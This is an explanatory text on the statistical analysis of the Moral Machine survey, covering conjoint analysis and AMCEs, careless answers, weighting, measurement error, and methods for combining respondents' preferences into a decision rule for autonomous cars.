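Careless answers affect the results differently depending on whether people click at random or answer as a joke. Random clicks weaken every preference without reversing it. If 14 percent of respondents had clicked at random, the 49-point preference for the young would have been 57 points among everyone else. Jokers can have a larger effect per person. If 5 percent of respondents always saved the elderly for fun, they would also reduce a 57-point preference to about 49.

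Weak preferences are more vulnerable to a small group of respondents who always follow the same rule. Respondents chose to leave the car on its course only 6 percentage points more often than they chose to swerve. The result would be the same if 6 percent of them always let the car go straight and the rest had no preference. The data can't show whether people in that group sincerely believed that a car should never change course or just found the rule easy to follow.

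The team compared the first and thirteenth scenarios of a session and found much the same preferences, so respondents don't seem to have become much more careless as they went along. This check can't detect people who were careless from the start.

### What outsiders found in the raw data

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths reanalysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. They fitted a simple model of people's choices and looked for the dilemmas where its predictions were least accurate. In the worst case, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats instead. Of 649 respondents, 99.4 percent chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent did.

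Ordinary chance can't produce this result, though Agrawal and colleagues treat it as noise. If the true figure were 26 percent, about 169 of the 649 answers would have been to kill the people, give or take a couple of dozen, but about 645 were. The number of answers is also strange. If the program chose group sizes and pairs evenly, these eight characters should have faced each other about 70 times in all, counting every version with signals, passengers or a different direction of travel, yet this one version has 649 answers. A fault in the site, or a person or program that submitted the same answer repeatedly, seems more likely than hundreds of visitors who independently preferred the pets.

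So few answers have no effect on a worldwide average. They matter to anyone who searches millions of dilemmas for surprises, because errors like this one rise to the top of the list. Agrawal and colleagues explain why with a short formula. If each observed result is the true value plus random error, then on average

(model − data)² = (model − truth)² + variance of the error

A large gap between model and data may therefore come from a bad model or bad data. The researchers trained a neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns from examples, on all the decisions, and compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the raw results. For the strange dilemma, the network predicted that 17 percent would kill the people, in line with the similar cases.

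They then recruited 2,086 new Mechanical Turk workers to test three of the patterns they had found, this time with attention checks. Five of the 28 dilemmas offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone, and anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once was excluded. Most of the patterns appeared again. As predicted, respondents were harder on a child crossing illegally when an adult was crossing too, in three of four comparisons. When no signal showed who was crossing legally, they gave less benefit of the doubt to men than to women, and less to large people than to athletes. Since these patterns reappeared among people who had passed the checks, careless clicking is unlikely to have created them in the original data.

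In the remaining experiment, when the choice was between a person and a dog, respondents saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 percent lower than they saved homeless, elderly or ordinary men. The species label in the Moral Machine's file groups criminals with everyone else under "Hoomans". The published preference for humans over pets is therefore an average that includes criminals, although the measure of social status leaves them out.

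## How do millions of choices become one number per preference?

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to reduce the Moral Machine's choices to nine numbers. This survey method randomly varies several attributes at once and estimates how each affects people's choices. Market researchers have used it since the 1970s to find out what consumers want. The nine numbers are average marginal component effects, or AMCEs, a measure from Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto's *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

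To study how Americans choose between presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues invented candidates with eight attributes, such as religion, income and military service, which allowed 186,624 combinations. Their 311 respondents judged only 3,466 candidates, far too few to show how popular any particular combination was. But the researchers could compare all the candidates who had served in the military with all those who had not.

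The AMCE is the change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one of its attributes changes, averaged over all the other attributes. In the Moral Machine an option is a group of characters, and to choose it is to spare it. For age, one would take a single set of circumstances, work out how likely respondents are to spare a young group in it, and subtract the figure for an old group in the same circumstances. One would then repeat this for every other set of circumstances and average the differences:

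AMCE = Σ [P(spare | young, s) − P(spare | old, s)] × w(s)

Here s is one set of circumstances, meaning the group's other attributes and everything about the group it faces. The weight w(s) is the share of the average given to those circumstances, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers still define the AMCE this way, for example in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026).

The average can hide large differences. In a second experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues asked Americans which of two immigrants to admit. Being a doctor rather than a janitor raised an immigrant's chances by 22 percentage points if the immigrant had no plans to look for work. If an employer had already offered a contract, it raised them by only 7 points, which could be due to chance. An AMCE for occupation averages such figures, so it depends on how each is weighted.

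### An AMCE from four decisions

Nobody can observe the same choice with only the age changed, but random assignment makes this unnecessary. If a program decides at random which groups are young, then young and old groups will on average be equally likely to be in the car, to cross legally and so on. An analyst can therefore subtract one simple average from another. Here are four invented decisions, with a 1 for the group that the respondent spared:

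| Decision | Young group | Old group | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boy, crossing | Elderly man, in the car | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Woman, in the car | Elderly woman, crossing | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Girl, crossing | Woman, crossing | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Man, in the car | Elderly man, crossing | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, or 50 percentage points. Four decisions are too few for the other attributes to balance out, but they do over millions of decisions.

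Awad and colleagues used linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. When the only explanatory variable is whether a group is young or old, the slope of the line equals the difference between the averages for young and old groups. The method therefore requires no theory of how people weigh one attribute against another.

### Why 0.49 means about three decisions in four

In the Moral Machine's main scenarios, a young group always faces an old one. If respondents spare the young group in a proportion P of decisions, they must spare the old group in the remaining 1 − P. The AMCE is then

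P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1

The reported AMCE for age is 0.49, so P, the share of decisions that spared the young, is (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2, or 74.5 percent. The AMCE for staying on course is 0.06, so respondents let the car go straight in 53 percent of decisions. An even split gives an AMCE of zero, so reading 0.49 as "about half of respondents preferred the young" would badly underestimate the preference.

The formula also doesn't match the original definition, which changes one group's age and leaves the other group unchanged. In the Moral Machine, that would put two old groups on the road, a scenario that the main data exclude. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that fits better. It treats the pair of options as the thing that varies, so it compares "young on this side, old on that side" with the reverse. Swapping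 the two groups' ages changes a respondent's chance of sparing the group on a given side from 1 − P to P, which is again a difference of 2P − 1.

Some researchers report P itself, called the "marginal mean", alongside the AMCE. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) gives both and warns that neither is "a majority preference". Likewise, the 74.5 percent is a share of decisions, not people.

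### The nine global preferences

All nine AMCEs in the *Nature* paper differ clearly from zero. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, with the scenarios used for each estimate. The last column gives the effect Awad and colleagues would expect if they added scenarios in which similar groups face each other.

| Preference | Scenarios used | With similar groups added |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Species | Half as large |
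| More characters over fewer | Number | Unchanged |
| Young over old (0.49) | Age | Half as large |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Two groups of pedestrians, with signals | Larger |
| Higher over lower status | Social value, without doctors, pregnant women or criminals | Half as large |
| Fit over large | Fitness | Half as large |
| Women over men | Gender | Half as large |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Pedestrians against passengers, no signals | Larger |
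| Staying on course over swerving (0.06) | All types | Larger |

Awad and colleagues say the three strongest preferences may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least essential topics for policymakers. They call the preferences for sparing women, athletes and executives weaker but clear. The strengths vary between countries, and these figures are averages over whoever visited the site.

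The figure for sparing more characters is an average over scenarios in which one group had one, two, three or four extra characters. There were about 1.5 million observations for each size of difference, and the preference grew with the number of extra lives. If most scenarios had offered only one extra life, the overall figure would have been lower for the same respondents.

### Which comparisons are fair?

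Awad and colleagues estimated the preference for pedestrians over passengers using only scenarios without traffic signals. Only pedestrians can cross on red, so comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would mix people's views about pedestrians with their views about jaywalkers.

Suppose respondents choose pedestrians over passengers 55 percent of the time when there is no signal, 60 percent when the pedestrians have a green light, and 30 percent when they have a red one. If the three cases are equally common, the overall figure is 48 percent and the AMCE is about −0.03, so an analyst would conclude that people slightly favour passengers. If the analyst uses only the cases without signals, the AMCE is +0.10, and people favour pedestrians. This restriction removes the effect of signals, but the result applies only to roads without them.

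For the legality preference, the team kept only scenarios with two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on green and the other on red.

The other preferences draw on scenarios both with and without signals, and the program showed scenarios without signals more often than those with a green or red light. If a signal changes how much people care about age, the plain average for age depends on how often the program showed one.

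Take 1,000 invented decisions about age:

| Scenario | Decisions | Respondents who spare the young | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 800 | 640 (80%) | 0.60 |
| Signal | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.20 |

In total, respondents spare the young in 760 of 1,000 decisions, for an AMCE of 0.52. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the unequal mix by giving more weight to decisions of a kind the design made rare. Each decision without a signal counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, and each decision with one counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times, so each kind has a total weight of 1,000. Respondents spare the young in 800 + 600 = 1,400 of the 2,000 weighted decisions, or 70 percent, and the AMCE falls to 0.40.

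Weighting can change the order of preferences. If the AMCE for saving more characters were 0.45 both with and without signals, age would rank above number in the unweighted figures but below it in the weighted ones.

Equal weights are a convention, though. Awad and colleagues reject the program's own frequencies because they don't reflect reality, but equal shares of green, red and no signal don't reflect it either. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights as a default, and suggest that analysts could use real-world frequencies instead. They also warn that researchers could exaggerate an effect by choosing weights that favour the combinations where it is strongest, so they want every study to state and defend its weights.

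### Three assumptions and how the team tested them

An AMCE has a causal interpretation only if three assumptions hold. The first is that a respondent's answer to a scenario does not depend on the other scenarios in the survey. It would fail if someone who had just sacrificed three old women spared the next one to make up for it. Results were similar for the first and thirteenth scenarios of a session, and Awad and colleagues found that effects differed only slightly across all 13 positions and never changed direction. This is fairly strong evidence for the assumption, since respondents in their first session have seen no scenarios before the first and twelve before the thirteenth. However, the comparison would miss changes that cancel out, such as some people becoming kinder to the old and others harsher.

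The second assumption is that an outcome's position on the screen makes no difference. The team estimated the AMCEs separately for the groups on the left and those on the right, and again found very similar results. But this check could hardly have failed, because the two estimates have to agree whenever opposite groups always meet, apart from small differences due to weighting or missing rows. For example, if respondents spare the young group 80 percent of the time when it is on the left and 70 percent when it is on the right, they must spare the old group 30 percent of the time when it is on the left and 20 percent when it is on the right. The AMCE is then 80 − 30 = 50 points on the left and 70 − 20 = 50 points on the right, although the position shifted people's answers by ten points.

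A direct comparison of the 80 with the 70 would be more informative. The assumption matters less here than the weak test might suggest, because the sides are assigned at random. A habit of clicking on the left can therefore weaken the measured preference for the young but can't create one.

The third assumption is random assignment, which the program should guarantee. To check this, the team weighted the data once by the proportions in the design and once by those in the collected data, and the results were nearly the same. The assumption also requires that every combination under study has some chance of appearing, so the AMCEs don't extend to pairings that the designers ruled out, such as two groups of passengers.

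### How the design affects the ranking

The main results exclude scenarios in which similar groups face each other, such as men against men. If these scenarios were equally represented in the data, Awad and colleagues would expect five effects to halve and three others to grow.

When two groups of the same age face each other, respondents spare one and sacrifice the other, so the survival rate in these pairs is exactly 50 percent whatever people think of age. If such pairs make up half the data, the survival rate of young groups is the average of 74.5 and 50 percent, or 62.25 percent. For old groups it is the average of 25.5 and 50 percent, or 37.75 percent. The AMCE therefore drops from 0.49 to 0.245, even though respondents' preferences are unchanged.

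The same change raises the AMCEs for attributes of the situation. Suppose people always spare the younger group and let the car go straight only when both groups are the same age. In scenarios that set young against old, the preference for staying on course has an AMCE of zero, because age decides every case. If the groups are the same age in half the scenarios, the AMCE rises to 0.50. Only the preference for more characters stays the same, since number has no scenarios of this kind.

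These shifts would reorder the list. The preference for humans over pets is below 0.8 in the *Nature* paper's chart, so halving it would give less than 0.4. Number ranks above age, which is 0.49, so it is at least 0.49 and would come first. Age would fall to 0.245, and the preference for legal crossing would grow and could well overtake it. If so, age, one of the three "building blocks", would be in the published top three only because of the choice of pairings.

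In *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, Ganter (2021) makes a more general version of this objection. He argues that AMCEs mix people's preferences with the composition of the options on offer, and so don't generally measure preferences. In the usual design, which assigns each option's attributes independently, a two-level attribute has the same value in both options half the time. Ganter proves that the attribute's AMCE can therefore never exceed 0.5, even if everyone always chooses the same way. With four equally likely levels the limit is 0.75, so an attribute can look more important just because the researcher gave it more levels.

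Ganter instead proposes the average component preference, which uses only pairs of options that differ in the attribute and measures how far people's choices depart from an even split. The Moral Machine's main scenarios already use such pairs. On his scale, the preference for the young would be 0.745 − 0.5 = 0.245, and adding scenarios with two young groups would not change it. But his measure would not fix the comparison with the preference for staying on course, which still depends on what else is at stake in the scenario.

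Awad and colleagues say that the nine AMCEs "can be also meaningfully compared to each other", which is true if they are read as a description of what decided people's choices in this set of scenarios. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* points out that AMCEs share a common scale but aren't rates at which people would trade one attribute for another. The AMCE for age (0.49) is about eight times the AMCE for staying on course (0.06), but it doesn't follow that age matters eight times as much.

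### Why a girl scores only 0.15

Awad and colleagues also estimated how the chance of survival changes when each type of character replaces an ordinary adult man or woman. They used the roughly one million completely random scenarios in which a character stands alone on one side.

A girl's chance of being spared is 15 percentage points higher than an adult's, and a cat's is 16 points lower. The baby in the stroller ranks highest, followed by the girl, the boy, the pregnant woman and then the two doctors. Large people, the homeless person, the elderly and the dog rank below an ordinary adult. Criminals rank between the dog and the cat.

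Replacing a man with a girl adds only 15 points, while young groups as a whole lead by 49, because the two figures come from different kinds of scenario. An age scenario sets a young group against an equal number of older people, whereas a random scenario may set a lone girl against anything from a single cat to five adults. Many respondents will sacrifice one person to save five whether that person is a girl or a man, and almost all will save either of them rather than a cat. Replacing the man with the girl changes the decision only in the closer cases, so the average difference is small. For the same reason, the 31 points between the girl and the cat don't measure how often people would save a girl over a cat in a direct choice between them.

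### Very precise, but not necessarily accurate

The standard error of the AMCE for age is 0.0008. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if one repeated the study with a new random sample. About 95 percent of such estimates would fall within two standard errors of their average, or about 0.0016 either way for age. The intervals are so narrow that Awad and colleagues left them off their main chart.

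To calculate these errors correctly, the team had to allow for two kinds of dependence in its data. Each decision is recorded in two rows, and the second adds no information, because sparing the young group means not sparing the old one. Decisions by the same person also tend to resemble each other. For example, someone who always lets the car go straight gives 13 answers per session that all reflect the same opinion on swerving.

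Like Hainmueller and colleagues, the team clustered standard errors by respondent, which treats people rather than rows of data as the independent units. If the roughly 6 million decisions about age were all independent, the standard error would be about 0.0004. The reported figure is twice that, partly because of the clustering and partly because unequal weights make an estimate less precise.

Clayton and colleagues think that putting each decision in two rows needlessly creates a problem that researchers then have to correct, although they accept that clustering corrects the standard errors. They recommend one row per decision, which also makes it easier to study attributes that are always opposite, as in the Moral Machine. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes the two-row method as still popular.

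A small standard error does not rule out bias, an error that would recur each time the study was repeated. Suppose the AMCE for age would be 0.40 among all adults, but the site attracts people for whom it is 0.49. The team would report an interval from about 0.488 to 0.492, which excludes the correct value. Four times as many visitors of the same kind would halve the width of the interval but leave the error at 0.09. More responses also would not correct bias from people misreading the icons or answering differently from how they would want a real car to act.

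### What happens when people answer the same question twice

Clayton and colleagues have measured one such bias in other conjoint surveys. They repeated eight published political studies, on topics such as immigration and housing, with new samples of Americans. After each set of five choices, respondents saw the first choice again with the two options switched between left and right. They chose the same option 77 percent of the time on average, with a range of 73 to 81 percent across studies. Random choices would match 50 percent of the time. All of these respondents had passed an attention check, so obvious carelessness can't explain the result.

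The researchers model this as swapping: with some probability τ, a respondent reports the opposite of their real preference. Two answers agree if neither or both are swapped, so the probability of agreement is

1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Agreement of 75 percent implies that τ is about 0.15. If a proportion P of real preferences favour the young, the reported proportion is P(1 − τ) + (1 − P)τ, and the AMCE shrinks to

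(2P − 1) × (1 − 2τ)

When τ is 0.15, the estimated effect is only about 70 percent of the true effect. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 2τ corrects this. A larger sample would not, because it would only estimate the shrunken effect more precisely.

If Moral Machine respondents were equally inconsistent, the true AMCE for age would be about 0.69 instead of 0.49, and people would prefer to spare the young in about 85 percent of decisions. The preference for staying on course would be 0.08 or 0.09 instead of 0.06. Nobody can check this from the main data, because the site had some 26 million scenarios and almost never showed anyone the same one twice.

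The figure from political surveys may not apply to the Moral Machine. Those surveys used tables of text, whereas the Moral Machine used pictures, which might be easier to compare or easier to misread. Many of its dilemmas also have one overwhelming consideration, such as four extra lives. Clayton and colleagues found that agreement hardly varied with the content of a choice, except in extreme and artificial cases, but a runaway car that must hit either a dog or a doctor may be such a case. If people make fewer mistakes in the easy dilemmas, the correction should be smaller for species than for gender, and the gaps between the nine preferences would narrow. A uniform correction would instead enlarge every effect by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

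The error rate can also differ between groups of people, so one group may appear to care less about age only because its members answer less consistently. Clayton and colleagues show that correcting for these errors can shrink or even reverse a difference between two groups.

To get more precise estimates, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, asked respondents to rank three or more options instead of choosing between two. A ranking of four options implies six pairwise choices, so each question yields more information. The AMCEs were similar to those from ordinary forced choices, and the standard errors were 12 to 13 percent smaller with three options and up to 55 percent smaller with six.

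The method requires two extra assumptions. People must rank consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and a third option must not affect how they compare the other two. Robinson and colleagues recommend four options as a compromise, because longer lists are harder to rank. The gain is unnecessary for the Moral Machine's worldwide averages, but it could help a study with only a hundred respondents in a country.

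## Can many people's choices be combined into one rule for a machine?

A machine in a dilemma has to pick one outcome, so guiding it with survey data requires a rule that turns conflicting answers into a single choice. The nine AMCEs, the average effects that Awad and colleagues estimated from the Moral Machine, could be a starting point, though an average can favour an outcome that most people reject.

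### When the average and the majority disagree

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that an AMCE does not show what the majority prefers, because it mixes the direction of people's preferences with their strength. In their example, five voters choose between candidates who differ in sex and party. The same thing can happen with cars. Suppose that a group is either young or old and contains either one person or five. Three respondents always spare the larger group, and spare the young only if the groups are the same size. The other two always spare the old, whatever the numbers. If every young group meets every old group once, the votes are:

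| Young group | Old group | Votes to spare the young | Votes to spare the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Five | 3 | 2 |
| Five | One | 3 | 2 |
| One | Five | 0 | 5 |
| One | One | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 11 |

The young receive 9 of 20 votes, or 0.45, and the old receive 0.55, so the AMCE for being young is −0.10. (Abramson and colleagues also count contests between candidates of the same sex, and get −1/15.) Yet three of the five respondents prefer the young when all else is equal, and the young win the vote in three of the four dilemmas. The AMCE is still negative because those three respondents drop their preference whenever it would save fewer people, while the other two would let five young people die to save one old person.

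This reversal can't occur in the Moral Machine's age scenarios, because they always have equal numbers of people on each side. That leaves only the first and last rows, where the young get 6 votes of 10. But those scenarios still vary in who is in the car and who is crossing legally, and either factor could cause a similar reversal.

A large AMCE limits how many respondents can lean the other way. If everyone answers the same number of age scenarios, let m be the share of respondents who spare the young more often than not. Even if those people always spare the young, the rest do so at most half the time, so the overall share of choices that spare the young, P, cannot exceed m + (1 − m)/2. This means m is at least 2P − 1, which is the AMCE. The published AMCE of 0.49 for age therefore means that at least 49 percent of respondents lean towards the young, just short of a majority. For staying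 on course, the AMCE of 0.06 means only that at least 6 percent lean that way.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom had introduced the AMCE, accept the arithmetic but defend the measure because it gives an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what most election researchers want to know. For example, most voters might mildly prefer a right-handed candidate, but handedness would change hardly any votes, so the AMCE would correctly be near zero. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, concludes that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and differ only on whether it is useful. The dispute arises only because an attribute's effect can vary with the other attributes and from one respondent to another.

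The defence is weaker for a car than for an election, because a car cannot spare 45 percent of a group in the way that a candidate can gain two points of vote share. The car's designers might care more about two other quantities that Imai describes: how often an option with a given attribute would win a majority, and what fraction of people prefer that attribute. In the example, these are 75 percent and 60 percent, while the vote share is 45 percent, all from the same five respondents. Imai notes that estimating either quantity requires a model of people's preferences.

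### A model of each voter, then an average

Noothigattu and colleagues modelled the preferences of each of the 1.3 million people in their Moral Machine data. Their method has four steps: collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes, learn a model of that person's preferences, combine the models into one, and use the combined model to choose when a dilemma arises.

The model of a voter is a list of 23 weights, one for each of the 22 features that describe an outcome and one for the total number of characters. Multiplying features by weights and adding up gives the outcome a score, or utility. The voter usually picks the outcome with the higher score, but with some randomness:

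P(choose x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If a voter's weights give one outcome a score of 1.2 and the other 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the model predicts that the voter will choose the first outcome 69 percent of the time. Equal scores give 50 percent. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

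Next, Noothigattu and colleagues average each weight across all voters. They prove that the averaged weights give every outcome a score as close as possible to the mean of the voters' own scores. To decide, the car only has to compute one score per outcome and choose the highest. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas evaluating 1.3 million models would take far too long.

Familiar voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts first places, for instance, while the Borda count gives an option a point for every rival ranked below it. But Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that if a single model of this kind generates all the ballots, any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and under which gaining support never hurts an option, will accept the option with the highest score in the model. They therefore regard the choice of rule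 as moot.

That conclusion depends on the earlier averaging. The theorem applies to ballots generated by the combined model, which treats all disagreement as random variation around one set of weights. Real voters may fall into opposed camps, in which case the rules can differ again. Suppose, with invented weights, that all five respondents from the car example add 3 points for four extra lives, but the three add 1 point for being young and the two subtract 5. The average weight for being young is (3 × 1 − 2 × 5) ÷ 5 = −1.4, so the combined model spares one old person rather than one young person, against the wishes of three respondents in five. It spares the young in only one of the four mixed dilemmas, while a separate vote on each would spare them in three.

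*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of adding up utilities: the sum favours minorities with strong opinions, a problem known as fanaticism, and it requires comparisons of utility between groups that are hard to justify. In this system, large weights need not mean strong feelings, because voters who answer consistently get larger weights than those who answer erratically. The average may therefore be influenced most by people who follow a simple rule.

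Noothigattu and colleagues tested their combined model on the Moral Machine data by comparing its choices with the winners of a Borda count among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2 percent of 3,000 test cases with two options and in 95.1 percent of cases with ten. Averaging the individual models therefore loses little, but the test does not check whether those models are accurate.

To check the individual models, the team simulated voters whose true weights were known. With 10 features and 30 choices per voter, the learned models picked the right collective winner 84.3 percent of the time, and with 100 choices 92.4 percent. With 20 features and 30 choices, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent. Weights are harder to estimate for real Moral Machine voters, because each has 23 weights and made only about 14 choices. Many different sets of weights will fit 14 choices perfectly, and there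 is no way to tell from the data which set is right.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data per person but expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging cancels random errors, but not errors that many of the models share. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about kidney allocation, argues that aggregated preferences can't represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate. More data per person helps. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, a few dozen people who knew the work answered up to 100 questions each, and the models built from their answers predicted roughly 90 percent of choices.

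### Learning about one respondent from the others

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim and colleagues try to infer more from each respondent's 13 answers. They first replace the characters with 18 more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as both "female" and "doctor". A respondent's choices about girls then also give evidence about how they value old women. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the difference between the two outcomes' scores gives the probability of swerving, much as in the voting system.

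The main change is to use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which adds a second level. It assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the norm of a group, such as a country, and it estimates the group norm and the individual weights together. The model also estimates how the weights correlate across people. If people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, a respondent's choice about an infant helps predict a later choice about a pregnant woman.

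Kim and colleagues took 10,000 random respondents who had finished a session and kept the first 13 answers of each. They drew samples of 4 to 128 of these people, fitted the hierarchical model to everyone's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models: one set of weights on characters for everybody, one set of weights on abstract features for everybody, and separate weights for each person with no group. The hierarchical model improved steadily as the sample grew. The model with separate weights for each person did not improve, because it doesn't use other people's answers to estimate a person's weights.

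This borrowing helps with most respondents but can misrepresent unusual ones. A session includes two age scenarios. If someone spares the old in both, in a country where most people spare the young, the model will give them a weight between their own answers and the national norm. That is a sensible guess, since two answers could be a fluke. But if the person really does prefer the old, the model makes them look more conventional than they are, and a rule built from such models will start from a population with too little disagreement. Kim and colleagues leave aggregation to Noothigattu and colleagues, who cite the hierarchical model as a remedy for having so few answers per voter.

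### Pooling all the answers

Other researchers predict the choices of respondents as a whole rather than those of individuals. Agrawal and colleagues did this with the 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. By comparing a simple model with a neural network, they found the oddities about criminals and children described earlier and also produced a usable model of the choices. They fitted each version to 80 percent of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

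| Model | What it takes into account | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A value for each character, added up | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | Both of these | 75.6% |
| Hybrid, first revision | Also the six character attributes, such as young against old | 76.0% |
| Hybrid, final revision | Also finer contrasts and combinations of up to three features | 76.8% |
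| Neural network | Any pattern in the characters, signal and direction | 76.8% |

The first revision addressed the dilemmas where the hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's. In these, the car was heading for a person crossing on red and could swerve into an animal crossing on green. In one, 30 percent of 2,541 respondents chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27 percent, but the hybrid predicted 70 percent because the hybrid's penalties for swerving and for jaywalking together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Respondents evidently put people before animals almost regardless of other features, so Agrawal and colleagues added a term for this preference. After three more rounds, the model matched the network and people could still read it line by line. A blind search would have had to cover more than 11,000 three-way combinations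 of features.

Together, these revisions raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy might have stopped at the hybrid model, which would have made a car run over jaywalkers to save dogs.

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* uses a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 104,000 adjustable numbers. Goel, Das and Chopra used 5.4 million records of choices by people who had filled in the Moral Machine's survey. They tested the network on the 1.7 million records whose scenario occurred only once and trained it on the rest, so that it could not succeed by memorising dilemmas. The network represents each type of character by who it is, how many there are and which side they are on. It correctly predicted 77.1 percent of the test choices, and smaller and larger versions scored between 76.5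 and 77.5 percent.

The network's output could change depending on which of the two outcomes came first. The researchers corrected this by running it on both orders and averaging the results. If the network predicts a 70 percent chance that group A is spared when A comes first, and 60 percent when A comes second, the final prediction is 65 percent.

Goel and colleagues then ran 20,000 artificial scenarios to see how each character affected the network's choices. With group sizes held constant, adding a pregnant woman to a group raised its chance of being spared by 12 percentage points, and a baby in a stroller raised it by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. The researchers hope that designers can find and correct the part of a network responsible for a prejudice, but their own results suggest that this will be hard. When they removed the 45 units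 that seemed to carry the network's ranking of characters, its agreement with that ranking fell only from 92.1 to 90.8 percent.

### How accurate could a model be?

An accuracy of 77 percent is close to the best possible for a model given only the dilemma, because respondents disagree. If 75 percent of them spare the girl in a dilemma, the best prediction is that everyone will, and it is wrong a quarter of the time. Across a whole dataset, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of respondents who choose the more popular option in each dilemma.

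Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling on prediction accuracy at 80.4 percent by counting how many respondents gave the most common answer to each dilemma. This estimate is somewhat too high because each person's answer helps determine the majority used to predict it. If three people each toss a coin, they will agree with their own majority 75 percent of the time on average, although nobody can predict a coin toss with better than 50 percent accuracy. The true ceiling for pedestrian dilemmas therefore probably lies between the network's 76.8 percent and 80.4 percent, which leaves little room for a better model to improve. The transformer's 77.1 percent isn't evidence that it is better than the earlier network, since it was tested on different scenarios and respondents.

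Response times give some support to the idea that the remaining errors reflect hard choices. Kim and colleagues examined 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. Respondents answered more slowly when the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50 percent. If the model had simply lacked the information to predict those cases, respondents would have had no reason to hesitate.

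A model that uses data on who is answering can exceed the ceiling for models that use only the dilemma. If half the population always spares passengers and the other half always spares pedestrians, a model of the dilemma alone is right half the time, while a model of each person could be right every time. Inconsistency in each person's answers then limits accuracy. If Moral Machine respondents were as inconsistent as those of Clayton and colleagues, about 13 percent of their answers would go against their real preferences, and a perfect model of each person would predict about 87 percent of answers correctly.

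None of these figures measures whether the choices are right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that researchers who score a machine by how closely it matches survey answers are treating those answers as a proxy for moral facts. Even if matching survey answers is the right goal, a rule that matches 77 percent of decisions overrules the other 23 percent. It matters a great deal whether those overruled decisions are spread across everyone or always come from the same people.

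### What happens to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how the averaging step of the voting system affects a minority. It considers a population made up of a majority and a minority, each with a single set of weights that can be drawn as an arrow. If the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree in a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged weights form a third arrow between the other two, and the minority wins more disputes the closer that arrow lies to its own.

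Feffer and colleagues find that the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and that its share shrinks as the groups grow further apart. For a minority of 30 percent, their model gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All dilemmas decided as the minority wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 76% |
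| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This result differs from the earlier example, where averaging favoured a minority, because Feffer and colleagues give every arrow the same length. Nobody gains influence by caring more or answering more consistently, so the larger group prevails. When the lengths differ, a minority with stronger or more consistent preferences can pull the average towards its own view. A designer who averages people's weights therefore has to decide whether to rescale them first, and that decision can determine which group prevails.

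Some methods are harsher on minorities than averaging. If the two groups voted on each dilemma separately, the minority would lose every dispute, at any angle. The same would happen if a car did whatever the pooled models predict most people would choose. Feffer and colleagues judge averaging by proportional influence, a standard that ordinary majority voting doesn't meet either.

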